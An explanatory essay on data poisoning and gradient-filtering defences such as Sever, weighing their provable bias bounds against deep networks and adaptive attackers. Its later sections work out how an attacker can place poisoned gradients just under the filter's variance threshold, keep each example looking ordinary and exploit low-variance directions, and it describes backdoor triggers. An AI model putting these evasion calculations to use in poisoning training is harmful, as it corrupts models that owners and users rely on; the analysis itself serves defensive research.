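# Why provable gradient-filtering guarantees weaken for deep networks under adaptive poisoning

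## Data poisoning, per-example gradients and the filter that screens them

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. One defence is gradient filtering, in which the defender works out which way each example pushes the model during training and discards the examples whose push looks abnormal. For some learning problems, theorists have proved a limit on what an attacker can achieve against such a filter.

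Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists several cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in under 24 hours in 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour, and someone fed near-copies of a ransomware family to the file-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from new submissions after release. Models that train on text and images from the open web are similarly exposed, and Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, consider it fairly practical to poison 1 to 5% of the samples.

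### Training as repeated averaging

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on a given example, and training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training uses the gradient because a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. A per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on a single training example.

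A trainer could compute the gradient over the whole dataset before every step. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a standard survey, contrasts that approach with the stochastic methods that now dominate. Stochastic gradient descent draws a small random batch of B examples, averages their gradients g₁ to g_B, and takes a step:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + … + g_B) / B

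η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The trainer then draws another batch and repeats the update, many thousands of times. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, treat the batch average as a noisy estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over the full data distribution. The variance of that estimate is inversely proportional to B.

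Poisoned examples enter the same average. If the attacker controls a fraction ε of the vectors, called the contamination fraction, the average shifts away from the clean average by ε times the gap between the attacker's average vector and the clean one. This shift is the bias. Larger batches average out random noise but don't reduce the bias, because the amount of poison grows in proportion to the batch. Lee and colleagues plotted gradients from three published attacks on image and language models, and the poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones, which is the practical reason for looking for poison among the large gradients.

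Theorists usually assume an attacker who can do more than add examples. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) assumes one who can inspect all n clean samples and replace any εn of them with arbitrary data. Its experiments use a weaker attacker who can only add examples.

### What attackers want and what they can submit

An untargeted attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers accuracy on all inputs until the model is useless. A targeted attack changes the answer on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model behave in a chosen way when an input contains a trigger. NIST credits BadNets as the first attack of this kind. The attackers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as one class, and the trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Ordinary accuracy checks usually expose an untargeted attack. For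 the other two, researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker sends data points, from gradient attacks, in which the attacker sends gradients. Gradient attacks need a setting in which someone other than the defender computes the gradients, usually federated learning. There, participants keep their data on their own devices, compute gradients locally, and send them to a server that averages them. A malicious participant, called Byzantine after a classic problem about faulty machines in a network, can send any vector. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) notes that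 some people find this threat unrealistic where the machines are mostly trustworthy, and that data poisoning looks much more plausible.

An attacker who can only submit data faces two limits that a gradient attacker does not. First, each vector they add to the average must be the gradient of an actual example. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny colour pictures, has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so most gradient vectors cannot be produced this way. Second, they usually prepare the examples once, before training, whereas a gradient attacker can respond to the model at every step. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a review of federated learning, accordingly rates data poisoning as a much weaker threat. Bouaziz and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from preparing the examples in advance and would shrink if the poisoner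 could also recompute them at each step. Theorists tend to work with the stronger attacker because a proof that covers arbitrary vectors also covers the gradients of real examples.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it. Lee and colleagues assume a "fully adaptive" attacker, who knows everything the defender knows except the random numbers that the filter draws. *Decoding FL Defenses* describes an attack that adds a harmful direction, multiplied by a factor γ, to the clean average and searches for the largest γ that still gets past the defence. Tests against such attackers matter. In the neighbouring field of adversarial examples, where the attacker alters inputs after training, NIST cites work in which Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 published defences with purpose-built attacks.

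Statisticians use "adaptive" a little differently. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls an adversary adaptive if it chooses the outliers after seeing the clean samples, and oblivious if it chooses them without seeing those samples. The paper's theorems hold for every choice of outliers, so reading the filter's code doesn't help an attacker break the guarantees, provided their conditions hold.

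### Ten gradient vectors, one of them planted

In a model with only two parameters, each gradient is an arrow in a plane. Nine clean examples have the gradients (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (1, −1), (2, −1) and (3, −1). The attacker adds a tenth example, whose gradient is (2, 10).

The mean of the nine clean vectors is (2, 0). Adding the planted vector moves the mean to (2, 1). The planted vector lies 10 units from the clean mean and makes up a tenth of the set, so the bias is 1.

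The variance in a given direction is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean, measured along that direction. The nine clean vectors have variance 2/3 in every direction. The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each parameter's entry, and the other cells hold the degree to which two entries vary together, which is zero here. The variance in any direction can be computed from Σ, and the largest of these variances is λ₁.

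Effective rank is the total variance (the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal) divided by λ₁. For the clean vectors it is 4/3 divided by 2/3, or 2, because the variance is equal in both directions. *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) treats effective rank as a measure of how hard a covariance matrix is to estimate. Effective rank never exceeds the number of dimensions, and it can be far smaller when a few directions carry most of the variance.

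With the planted vector included, horizontal variance falls slightly to 0.6 and vertical variance rises sharply to 9.6. The effective rank falls to about 1.06, so nearly all the spread now lies along a single line, in the direction of the planted vector.

A spectral filter makes use of exactly this. The version in *Sever* goes as follows.

1. Centre the vectors by subtracting the mean of all ten, (2, 1). The defender has to use the contaminated mean, having no way yet to know which vector is bad.
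2. Find the direction of largest variance. In matrix terms this is the top singular vector of the centred gradients, and here it is straight up.
3. Score each vector by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. If the scores add up to no more than a threshold set from the expected clean variance, stop. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, and remove every vector that reaches it.
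5. Go back to the beginning with what remains.

| Gradient vectors | Distance along top direction | Score | Chance of removal in this pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | none |
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 in 81 |
| (1, −1), (2, −1), (3, −1) | −2 | 4 | 4 in 81 |
| (2, 10), planted | 9 | 81 | certain |

The filter removes the planted vector, and about 95% of the time it removes nothing else. In that case, the second pass finds a mean of (2, 0) and a variance of 2/3 in every direction, and the filter stops. Otherwise, the filter also removes a few clean vectors. The method tolerates this because it needs to remove at least as many outliers as clean points on average, and losing a few clean points moves the mean very little.

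*Sever* trains the model until it settles, filters the gradients at the fitted parameters, and refits on the remaining examples. Refitting can expose poison that the filter missed. When Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a spam classifier with 3% poison and two rounds of filtering, 42 of 48 attacks left the error at 7% or below, but the worst of the other six raised it to 13.5%. The model had at first classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so they had zero gradients and correspondingly low scores. Once the first batch of poison was removed, the refitted model misclassified these emails and their scores rose sharply. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six attacks. Lee and colleagues instead filter during training, replacing the plain average of the gradients at every step, which takes more computation.

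### Why length is not enough

In the two-dimensional example, checking the vectors' lengths would have caught the planted one. This stops working with many parameters, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain with a simple case. Suppose the clean vectors have variance 1 in each of 10,000 directions. Every clean vector then lies about 100 units from the mean, because 10,000 squared deviations of roughly 1 add up to about 10,000, whose square root is 100. But the same vector is only about 1 unit from the mean along any single direction chosen in advance.

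Now suppose an attacker controls 1% of a million vectors and places all 10,000 of them 100 units from the mean in the same direction. They are as far from the mean as the clean vectors, but they move it by 1% of 100, or 1 unit, which is the typical clean deviation in that direction. This shift grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so with a billion parameters the same attack moves the mean by more than 300 units. The attack is detectable because the variance along the attacker's direction rises from 1 to about 100.

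If the attacker scattered the vectors in random directions, neither method would pick them out, but their effects on the mean would mostly cancel. Only what Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy" of outliers, all pulling the same way, shifts the mean much. To shift it by δ, the planted vectors must lie on average δ/ε from the clean mean in that direction, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance along it. So the filter can ignore harmless outliers and target the ones that shift the mean.

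Length is still useful for a first pass. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), one of the founding papers in this line of work, first drops points that lie much too far from too many of the others, then applies subtler checks. Used alone, length can do harm. Diakonikolas and colleagues built outliers for a regression task that fooled filters based on gradient length, distance from the mean gradient and other simple measures. Most of these filters did worse than no defence because they removed good data, which raised the share of poison in what remained.

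Some gradient screens inspect each example's gradient separately instead of comparing examples with one another. *GradSentry* (2026), which detects backdoor examples while a language model is fine-tuned, flags gradients whose energy spreads evenly over many singular directions. It relies on an observed difference between clean and poisoned examples, not on a limit on how far the average gradient can move.

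### What changes with a deep network

The first change is in the ratio of dimensions to examples. The spam classifier already had more dimensions (5,116) than training emails (4,137). Lee and colleagues put the gradients of modern networks at more than 2³⁰ dimensions, or over a billion. A batch of 256 gradients, once centred, spans at most 255 dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from so few vectors can be very inaccurate, and the filter depends on that estimate to decide which gradients are abnormal.

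The general result in Diakonikolas and Kane requires a number of samples proportional to d/ε, where d is the dimension. For a billion parameters and 1% contamination, that is on the order of a hundred billion examples. However, the dimension may overstate the difficulty. *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators* (2014) shows that, for normally distributed data, the error of the estimate depends on λ₁, the sample size and the effective rank, and not separately on the dimension. A billion-parameter network whose clean gradients vary mostly along a few dozen directions would be much easier to handle than its parameter count suggests.

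The other change is in the shape of the loss, which can be pictured as a landscape whose height is the loss at each setting of the parameters. For linear or logistic regression, the landscape is convex, with a single valley, so nearly level ground is close to the lowest point. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to turn a limit on the gradient into a limit on the loss itself. A deep network's landscape has many valleys, with ridges and plateaus between them. Their theorem still applies there, but it guarantees only an approximate critical point, where the gradient of the true loss is small. It doesn't limit the loss at that point or determine how the network responds to a trigger.

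A defender who meets the theorem's conditions therefore has a proof about the average gradient, but needs to protect the behaviour of the trained network. How much does that proof help with a deep network when the attacker knows the filter and designs the poison to pass it?

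## The case for filtering: an error bound that does not grow with model size

A robust aggregator is a way of averaging gradients that limits how far outliers can move the result. For most robust aggregators, this limit grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it provides almost no protection in a network with a billion parameters. The case for spectral filtering is that its limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

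### Why medians and trimmed means fail with many parameters

Robust averaging is easy when each example contributes a single number. The median barely moves when a few values are wildly wrong. The trimmed mean sorts the values, discards a small share at each end and averages the rest. If the clean values have variance 1 and the attacker controls a share ε of them, the trimmed mean moves by at most about √ε.

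The trimmed mean can be applied to each gradient coordinate separately, but the total error then grows with the number of parameters, d. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an attack that places the poisoned vectors at the edge of the clean range in every coordinate at once. This moves each coordinate of the trimmed mean by about √ε, and by Pythagoras's theorem the d errors combine into a total of √(εd). With 1% poison, the error is about 0.1 in each coordinate and more than 3,000 across a billion coordinates.

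The median does somewhat better when the clean vectors follow a normal distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane put its error at ε per coordinate, or ε√d overall, which is still about 300 for the same network. The plain average does at least as well once the defender removes vectors of abnormal length.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, treats each vector as a whole but has the same problem. Every vector pulls on this point with equal force, however far away it is. The clean vectors lie about √d away in all directions, so their pulls cancel. If the attacker's vectors all pull one way, the point drifts until the clean vectors pull back equally hard. At that distance, a drift of x produces a return pull of only about x/√d, so the forces balance when x is about ε√d.

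Statisticians have long known a rule without this weakness, the Tukey median, which is a point that is central along every direction, not just along the d coordinate axes. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and no known method does so in reasonable time as d grows. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a substitute that checks a finite grid of directions, but the number of directions it needs is exponential in d. For decades, every known rule that avoided the weakness was too slow to use when d was large.

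In 2016 two groups of computer scientists showed that a defender can check only the direction with the largest variance, which standard linear algebra finds quickly, instead of checking every direction. Lee and colleagues sort aggregators into weak ones, whose bias can grow with √d, where d is the gradient's dimension, and strong ones, whose bias stays within a constant multiple of √λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest variance of the clean gradients. When the contaminated fraction ε is included, the bias scales with √(εd)·√λ₁ for weak aggregators and √ε·√λ₁ for strong ones.

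### Why a shifted mean shows up as variance

The link sketched earlier between a shifted mean and a raised variance has a short proof, and the strong error bound follows from it. Suppose a share ε of a set of gradient vectors is planted and the rest are clean. Let D be the distance between the mean of the clean vectors and the mean of the planted ones, and consider the line through these two means.

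1. The mean of the whole set lies a fraction ε of the way along the line from the clean mean to the planted mean. The planted vectors have therefore shifted it by δ = εD, which means that D = δ/ε.
2. The variance of the whole set along this line has three parts. The clean vectors contribute (1 − ε) times their own variance, and the planted vectors contribute ε times theirs. The gap between the two means contributes ε(1 − ε)D².
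3. None of the three parts can be negative, so the total is at least ε(1 − ε)D². Substituting D = δ/ε turns this into (1 − ε)δ²/ε, or roughly δ²/ε when ε is small.
4. Suppose the filter has stopped because no direction has variance above a threshold V. The line is one of those directions, so (1 − ε)δ²/ε is at most V. Rearranging gives δ ≤ √(εV/(1 − ε)).

We can check this against the ten vectors from the earlier example. With ε = 0.1 and the planted vector 10 units from the clean mean, the gap contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. The clean vectors contribute 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the single planted vector adds nothing because it has no variance of its own. The total is 9.6, which matches the vertical variance found earlier.

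The number of dimensions does not appear in these steps because the argument takes place on a single line. The argument also assumes nothing about what the planted vectors look like. An attacker who knows V can work out exactly how far to place them without triggering the filter, but can shift the mean only as far as step 4 allows, because any larger shift pushes the variance over the threshold. With V set at 12 times the clean variance, the figure used in the proof for *Sever*, 1% of planted vectors can shift the mean by at most about 0.35 clean standard deviations.

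### Stability of the clean data

The remaining gap is that Step 4 compares the final mean with the mean of only the clean vectors still in the set. The attacker may have replaced some clean vectors, and the filter may have removed others. If losing a few of them could move the clean mean far, the limit on δ would be of little use.

Theorists close this gap with a condition called stability. Diakonikolas and Kane's definition first rescales the data so that the clean variance is 1 in every direction. A set of vectors is then stable at level s if, after any ε share of it is deleted, the mean of the remaining vectors lies within s of the true mean and their variance in each direction lies within s²/ε of 1. No small subset therefore has much effect on the mean. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) proposed a closely related criterion in *Resilience*.

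Limited variance is enough to make a large sample stable, for much the same reason as in the proof above. Deleting vectors moves the mean a lot only if the deleted ones lie far out on one side. Because the variance is an average of squared distances, an ε share of the vectors can lie at most about √(λ₁/ε) from the mean on average. Deleting them therefore moves the mean by at most about ε times that distance, or √(ελ₁). Adding the two shifts gives a total bias of order √(ελ₁).

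The stability level improves when the clean vectors have lighter tails, meaning fewer extreme values. For data with equal variance in every direction and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Diakonikolas and Kane give a level of about ε√log(1/ε). At 1% contamination that is about 0.02, compared with 0.1 when only the variance is bounded.

No other rule can improve on √ε by more than a constant factor if the defender knows only the variance limit. For example, one clean dataset might contain only 0s, while another is 99% 0s and 1% 10s, with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of just under 1. An attacker who controls 1% of the first dataset can make it look exactly like the second by setting that 1% to 10. The defender cannot know whether the 10s are genuine, so any estimate of the mean must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases, however much data the defender collects.

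The usual estimate of how much data a defender needs for stability is of order d/ε examples, which the earlier section put at a hundred billion for a large network. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that far fewer can be enough when the effective rank is low. The error has one part of order √(ελ₁), caused by the attacker, and another that depends on the total variance divided by the number of examples. Since the total variance is λ₁ times the effective rank, the second part drops below the first once there are about (effective rank)/ε examples. A billion-parameter model whose gradients have an effective rank of 50 would then need around 5,000 examples at 1% contamination, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

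### *Sever*'s theorem

All of this concerns the mean of a list of vectors. Diakonikolas and colleagues turned it into a statement about training. Their central result, Theorem 2.1, assumes that at least a share 1 − ε of the training examples are good in two respects, for some number σ:

- At every parameter setting w in the allowed region, the gradients of the good examples have variance at most σ² in every direction.
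- At every such w, the average gradient of the good examples lies within σ√ε of the gradient of the true loss, which is the average loss over the whole clean distribution.

The theorem also assumes that training ends at a point where the average gradient over the training set has norm at most γ, a small tolerance. Under these conditions, with probability at least 9/10, *Sever* returns parameters at which the gradient of the true loss has norm at most γ + O(σ√ε), where O(σ√ε) means at most a fixed multiple of σ√ε. *Sever* therefore finds an approximate critical point of the true loss, and the bound on the gradient there depends on γ, the amount of poison and the clean variance, but not on d.

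*Sever* removes each example with a probability proportional to its score, so the group with the larger total score loses more examples on average. The proof considers two cases. If the planted examples have shifted the mean only slightly, the clean examples have an average score of at most 6σ². The filter acts only when the average over all examples exceeds 12σ², so the clean examples account for no more than half the total. If the shift is large, the planted examples must lie proportionally farther from the mean than the clean ones because there are far fewer of them, and squaring the distances gives them the larger total.

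On average, the filter removes at least as many planted examples as clean ones. The number of planted examples still present plus the number of clean ones removed therefore starts at εn or less and does not increase on average. By a standard result on such processes, the chance that this sum ever reaches 10εn is at most 1/10. So with probability at least 9/10, the filter discards at most 11εn examples in total. The argument needs two-thirds of the data to survive, so it covers contamination of up to about 3%.

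Once the filter removes no more examples, the variance of the remaining gradients is below the threshold in every direction. By the earlier argument, their average is then within O(σ√ε) of the true gradient. Training has already reduced the norm of that average to at most γ, so the true gradient has norm at most γ + O(σ√ε).

The proof uses only the gradients at the parameters where training stopped, not the shape of the loss, so the same argument works whether those gradients come from a linear model or a deep network. Defenders can therefore claim the theorem for neural networks, provided the two conditions hold there, which the next section examines.

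### What a convex loss adds

A small gradient is a modest result, but for convex losses Diakonikolas and colleagues use it to bound how far the loss at *Sever*'s answer is above the minimum. Along the straight line from that answer to the best parameter setting, the slope of a convex loss never decreases. The slope is small at the start, because the theorem limits it, and nearly zero at the end, because that is the minimum, so it must be small all the way. The difference in loss between the two points is at most the largest size of the slope times the length of the line.

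The argument is stronger if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate ξ. The slope is then small only near the minimum, so *Sever*'s answer, where the slope is small, must be close to it. The loss there exceeds its minimum by at most an amount proportional to the square of the slope.

| Shape of the true loss | Guarantee for *Sever*'s answer |
|---|---|
| Any shape | Gradient at most γ + O(σ√ε) |
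| Convex, with parameters in a region of radius r | Loss within O((σ√ε + γ)r) of the minimum |
| Strongly convex, with curvature at least ξ | Loss within O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ) of the minimum |

Leaving γ aside, a hundredfold cut in the poison reduces the excess loss tenfold in the second row and a hundredfold in the third.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also applied the theorem to particular models. For support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and for logistic regression, about d/ε examples bring the loss within roughly ε^(1/4) of the best possible. For linear regression, the error in the parameters falls to about √ε, but the proof requires about d⁵/ε² examples.

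*Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) corrects a mistake in *Sever*'s estimate of how many examples make its conditions hold. The corrected figure is of order dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴, where L is the maximum distance between a clean gradient and the average. If L is ten times σ and ε is 1%, this comes to about 20,000 examples per parameter. The paper's own algorithm achieves the same error with about d/ε examples, or 100 per parameter, and the paper proves that no method can achieve this error with substantially fewer in general. The algorithm requires only the average loss to be smooth, whereas *Sever* requires every individual loss to be smooth. But the paper covers only convex problems, so its improvement does not extend to deep networks.

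### Filtering once or at every step

*Sever* filters once training has settled, but a defender can also filter at every step. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018), developed at the same time as *Sever*, takes this approach. The true gradient is the mean of a distribution, so any robust method for estimating a mean can estimate it. The paper's theory covers convex losses and uses a fresh batch of data at each step to avoid statistical complications. In an experiment on artificial regression data with 10% outliers, the method's error stayed roughly level as the number of dimensions grew, while the errors of all the competing methods rose.

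Diakonikolas and colleagues also analyse a per-step version, which needs weaker assumptions. *Sever* requires one set of good examples that works at every parameter setting, while the per-step version allows a different good set at each setting. The per-step version also reaches an approximate critical point without convexity. They still preferred to filter at the end, because a filtering pass over the whole dataset takes far more computation than an ordinary step of stochastic gradient descent, and few of the passes in their trials removed anything. Filtering at the end also let them use existing training software unchanged. Faster filters have since changed this comparison of computation, as a later section discusses.

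When gradients arrive from many machines, the usual approach is now to filter them at every step. Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, proved that stochastic gradient descent with a spectral filter tolerates up to a quarter of the machines being malicious. For non-convex losses, it reaches an approximate stationary point about as quickly as ordinary training does without an attacker. The remaining error has one part due to differences between the machines' datasets and two parts that shrink as the batch grows. Of those two, the part due to the attack is proportional to the number of parameters, d, so a larger network needs a proportionally larger batch to keep it fixed. The attacker's share of the bound does not depend on d when the clean variance per direction is given, but it does when that variance has to come from a small batch.

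In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) explain why the per-step approach is flexible by treating a robust aggregator as a source of slightly wrong gradients and applying existing theory on gradient descent with errors. For strongly convex losses, the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a floor. This floor is proportional to the share of malicious machines and to the squared differences among honest gradients, and inversely proportional to the curvature. No distributed algorithm can get below it by more than a constant factor.

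### How *Sever* did in its own experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested *Sever* on ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, and on support vector machines. For ridge regression, they used artificial data with 5,000 training points in 500 dimensions and a drug discovery dataset with 3,084 training points and 1,000 test points in 410 dimensions. They built outliers that pushed the fitted model towards predicting zero for everything. For support vector machines, they used artificial data in 500 dimensions and the Enron spam emails described earlier, with 1,035 held back for testing. Here they used an existing attack that was already known to get past common outlier detectors, and they ran it in 96 settings on the spam data.

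The *Sever* paper compared its method with no defence, four filters based on simpler measures such as the loss or the length of the gradient, and RANSAC, which fits the model to many random subsets and keeps the best fit.

| Task | Outliers | Error without poison | *Sever* | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam, share misclassified | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |

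The figures for spam are each method's worst error under any setting of the attack. *Sever* roughly halved the damage, though its error was still more than double that of a model trained on clean data. In the 3% outlier case described earlier, it needed a third round of filtering to bring its worst error down from 13.5%.

On the artificial classification data, *Sever*'s error never exceeded 9.05%, compared with 5.8% without poison. A filter that removed the examples with the largest loss had an error above 30% with only 1.5% outliers. In regression, *Sever*'s error stayed small even under attacks tuned specifically to hurt it.

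These were good results for 2019, but they don't test the theorem. The proof relies on a random cutoff and on filtering until the variance falls below a threshold. In the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples, set from the known amount of poison, and repeated this a fixed number of times. They also chose the strength of the regression and classification penalties using clean data, which a real defender might not have.

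The datasets were also far smaller than the proofs require. With 410 dimensions, d⁵ alone is more than ten trillion, and the drug dataset had 3,084 training points. *Sever* evidently works in some conditions that its theory doesn't cover, but the experiments can't show how tight the proved bound is. Both models were also convex. Diakonikolas and colleagues present *Sever* as suitable for neural networks, and the theorem permits that, but they didn't train one.

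## The case against: why even a perfect filter promises little for a deep network

Even if the defender has unlimited computing power and runs the spectral filter exactly as its proof requires, a sceptic can argue that the proof guarantees almost nothing for a deep network. The proof's conditions may not hold, and even when they do, the bias the guarantee permits can be larger than the gradient that training should follow.

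### Conditions that must hold at every parameter setting

*Sever*'s theorem requires the variance of the clean gradients to be at most σ² at every parameter setting in the allowed region. The poison influences where training stops, so this bound must hold wherever the attacker could steer the model.

A single σ for the whole region is a strong assumption, even for a very simple model. Suppose a model with one parameter w predicts y as wx, the data satisfy y = 3x exactly, and the loss is half the squared error. Each example's gradient is then x²(w − 3). Every gradient is zero at w = 3, and the variance grows without limit as the square of the distance from 3. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that a uniform limit on the spread fails for least-squares regression in general. The defender can confine w to a region and use the largest σ there, but that value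 is far too large near the solution.

An appendix by Diakonikolas and colleagues relaxes the condition by letting σ grow in proportion to the distance from the best parameters. If the loss is strongly convex, the defender can then run *Sever* repeatedly on smaller and smaller regions until the bound no longer depends on that growth. This step relies on strong convexity, which the loss of a deep network lacks.

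Ruan and colleagues use a different relaxation, common in federated learning, that lets the squared spread of the honest gradients be as large as G² plus B² times the squared length of their average. In the one-parameter example, G is zero, and B² is 2 if x follows a standard normal distribution. But according to a theorem that Gaucher and colleagues quote, no distributed algorithm can give a guarantee that holds for every problem with a given B once the malicious share exceeds 1/(B² + 2). This limit is 25% when B² is 2 and 1% when B² is 98.

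The theorem also needs a great deal of data, and the amount grows with the number of parameters, d. The variance condition must hold for infinitely many directions and parameter settings, so Diakonikolas and colleagues check it on a finite grid of both, whose size grows exponentially with d. At each grid point, the chance that a clean sample violates the condition falls exponentially with the number of examples, so that number has to grow in proportion to d to make a violation unlikely anywhere on the grid.

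At the corrected figure from the previous section, about 20,000 examples per parameter, a billion-parameter network would need 20 trillion examples. This assumes that clean gradients lie within 10σ of the average. The maximum distance is at least the typical distance, which is √λ₁ times the square root of the effective rank, so a network whose clean gradients spread over thousands of directions needs even more data.

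Filtering at every step avoids the grid over parameter settings, but the attacker's contribution to Data and Diggavi's bound still depends on the number of parameters, d. That contribution is proportional to (σ²/b)(1 + d/R), where σ² is already the total variance over all parameters, b is the batch size on each machine, and R is the number of machines. With a billion parameters and 1,000 machines, d/R is a million, so each machine would need a batch about a million times larger to offset it.

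### When effective rank can replace the number of parameters

Some of this dependence on d comes from the method of proof. For estimating a single mean, the effective rank r can replace d, as the previous section described and *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) states.

The result applies to a sample drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In training, the parameters therefore must not depend on the examples whose gradients the defender is filtering. This condition holds on the first pass through the data, when every batch is new, but not once training returns to the same examples, because the parameters then depend on those examples and on the poison. *Sever* filters at parameters fitted to the same data it is screening, so effective rank cannot simply replace d in its theorem.

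The batch also has to contain at least about r/ε examples, where r is the effective rank and ε is the poisoned fraction. With a batch of 256 and 1% poison, the effective rank must be below about 2.6. In a smaller batch, sampling noise can add more error than the attacker does. This noise is also present in ordinary training and averages out over many steps, but it inflates the variance that the defender measures. For roughly normal gradients, the largest variance in a clean batch of m examples is of order λ₁(1 + r/m). If r is ten times the batch size, the defender must raise the threshold about elevenfold to avoid discarding clean examples at every step, and the attacker can then shift the mean about 3.3 times as far.

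### How far an attacker can push under the variance test

Suppose every condition holds and the defender knows λ₁ exactly. In units where λ₁ is 1, distances are in clean standard deviations along the noisiest direction. The attacker places all the poisoned vectors at the same point, a distance z from the clean mean along that direction, because scattering them would add variance without moving the mean further.

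The poison shifts the mean by εz, and the variance formula derived earlier gives a total variance along the line of (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)z². *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* gives two thresholds from earlier work, 9 times the clean variance and √20 (about 4.5) times. With 1% poison and a threshold of 9, the attacker solves 0.99 + 0.0099z² = 9 to get a z of about 28, which moves the mean by 0.28 clean standard deviations.

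| Poison | Threshold (× clean variance) | Distance of poison (standard deviations) | Shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 28 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 19 | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 89 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 59 | 0.06 |

A tenfold cut in the poison reduces the shift only about threefold, because the attacker can move the remaining vectors further out. The HiDRA attack, which a later section examines, reaches this bound. Lowering the threshold to 1.1 would cut the shift at 1% poison to 0.03, but the defender would then have to know the clean variance to within 10% at every step, even as training changes it. If the estimate is slightly too low, the filter removes clean data.

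A planted gradient 28 standard deviations from the mean may not stand out by its length. A clean gradient typically lies about √r standard deviations from the mean, where r is the effective rank, so once r passes 800 the planted gradients are no further away than the clean ones. The variance test also misses them, because the attacker chose z to keep the total below the threshold. At this first level of hiding, the poison passes the test on the whole set, but any defender who plotted the scores along the right direction would see a cluster far from everything else.

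A more careful attacker also makes each example look ordinary by itself. If the clean scores follow a normal distribution, about 5% of them lie more than 2 standard deviations from the mean, so a poisoned example placed 2 standard deviations out does not stand out. Such poison adds only 0.04 to the variance and shifts the mean by 0.02, a fourteenth of the shift possible under the variance test alone. This much smaller shift suggests that the defender benefits from combining the variance test with a check on individual scores.

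Still, a small shift can matter if it always points the same way. In a batch of 256, random sampling error along this direction is about 0.06, three times the shift of 0.02. Over k steps, the random errors partly cancel and add up to about 0.06√k, while the shift adds up to 0.02k. The shift overtakes the random error after about ten steps, and training takes many thousands. This assumes the attacker can keep pushing in one direction as the model changes, which is much easier for someone submitting gradients than for someone who prepared a dataset in advance.

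Checking individual scores also depends on clean gradients rarely lying far from the mean. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, cite evidence that gradient lengths for language data follow a power law, with a few gradients far larger than the rest. They attribute this to the rarity of most sentence completions. A defender who discards everything beyond 2 standard deviations would then lose much legitimate but unusual text. Raising the cutoff to 10 standard deviations would let the attacker shift the mean by 0.1.

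### Quiet directions

The filter uses the same threshold in every direction, based on the noisiest one. Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in some other direction. The attacker can still raise the variance there to 9. With 1% poison, this means placing the poisoned gradients at a distance of 30, which shifts the average by 0.30, or 30 times the clean standard deviation. A threshold matched to that direction's clean variance would have limited the shift to about 0.003.

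The harm this does depends on the true gradient in that direction. If the average clean gradient there is about one local standard deviation, or 0.01, the attacker's push is 30 times as strong and can reverse it.

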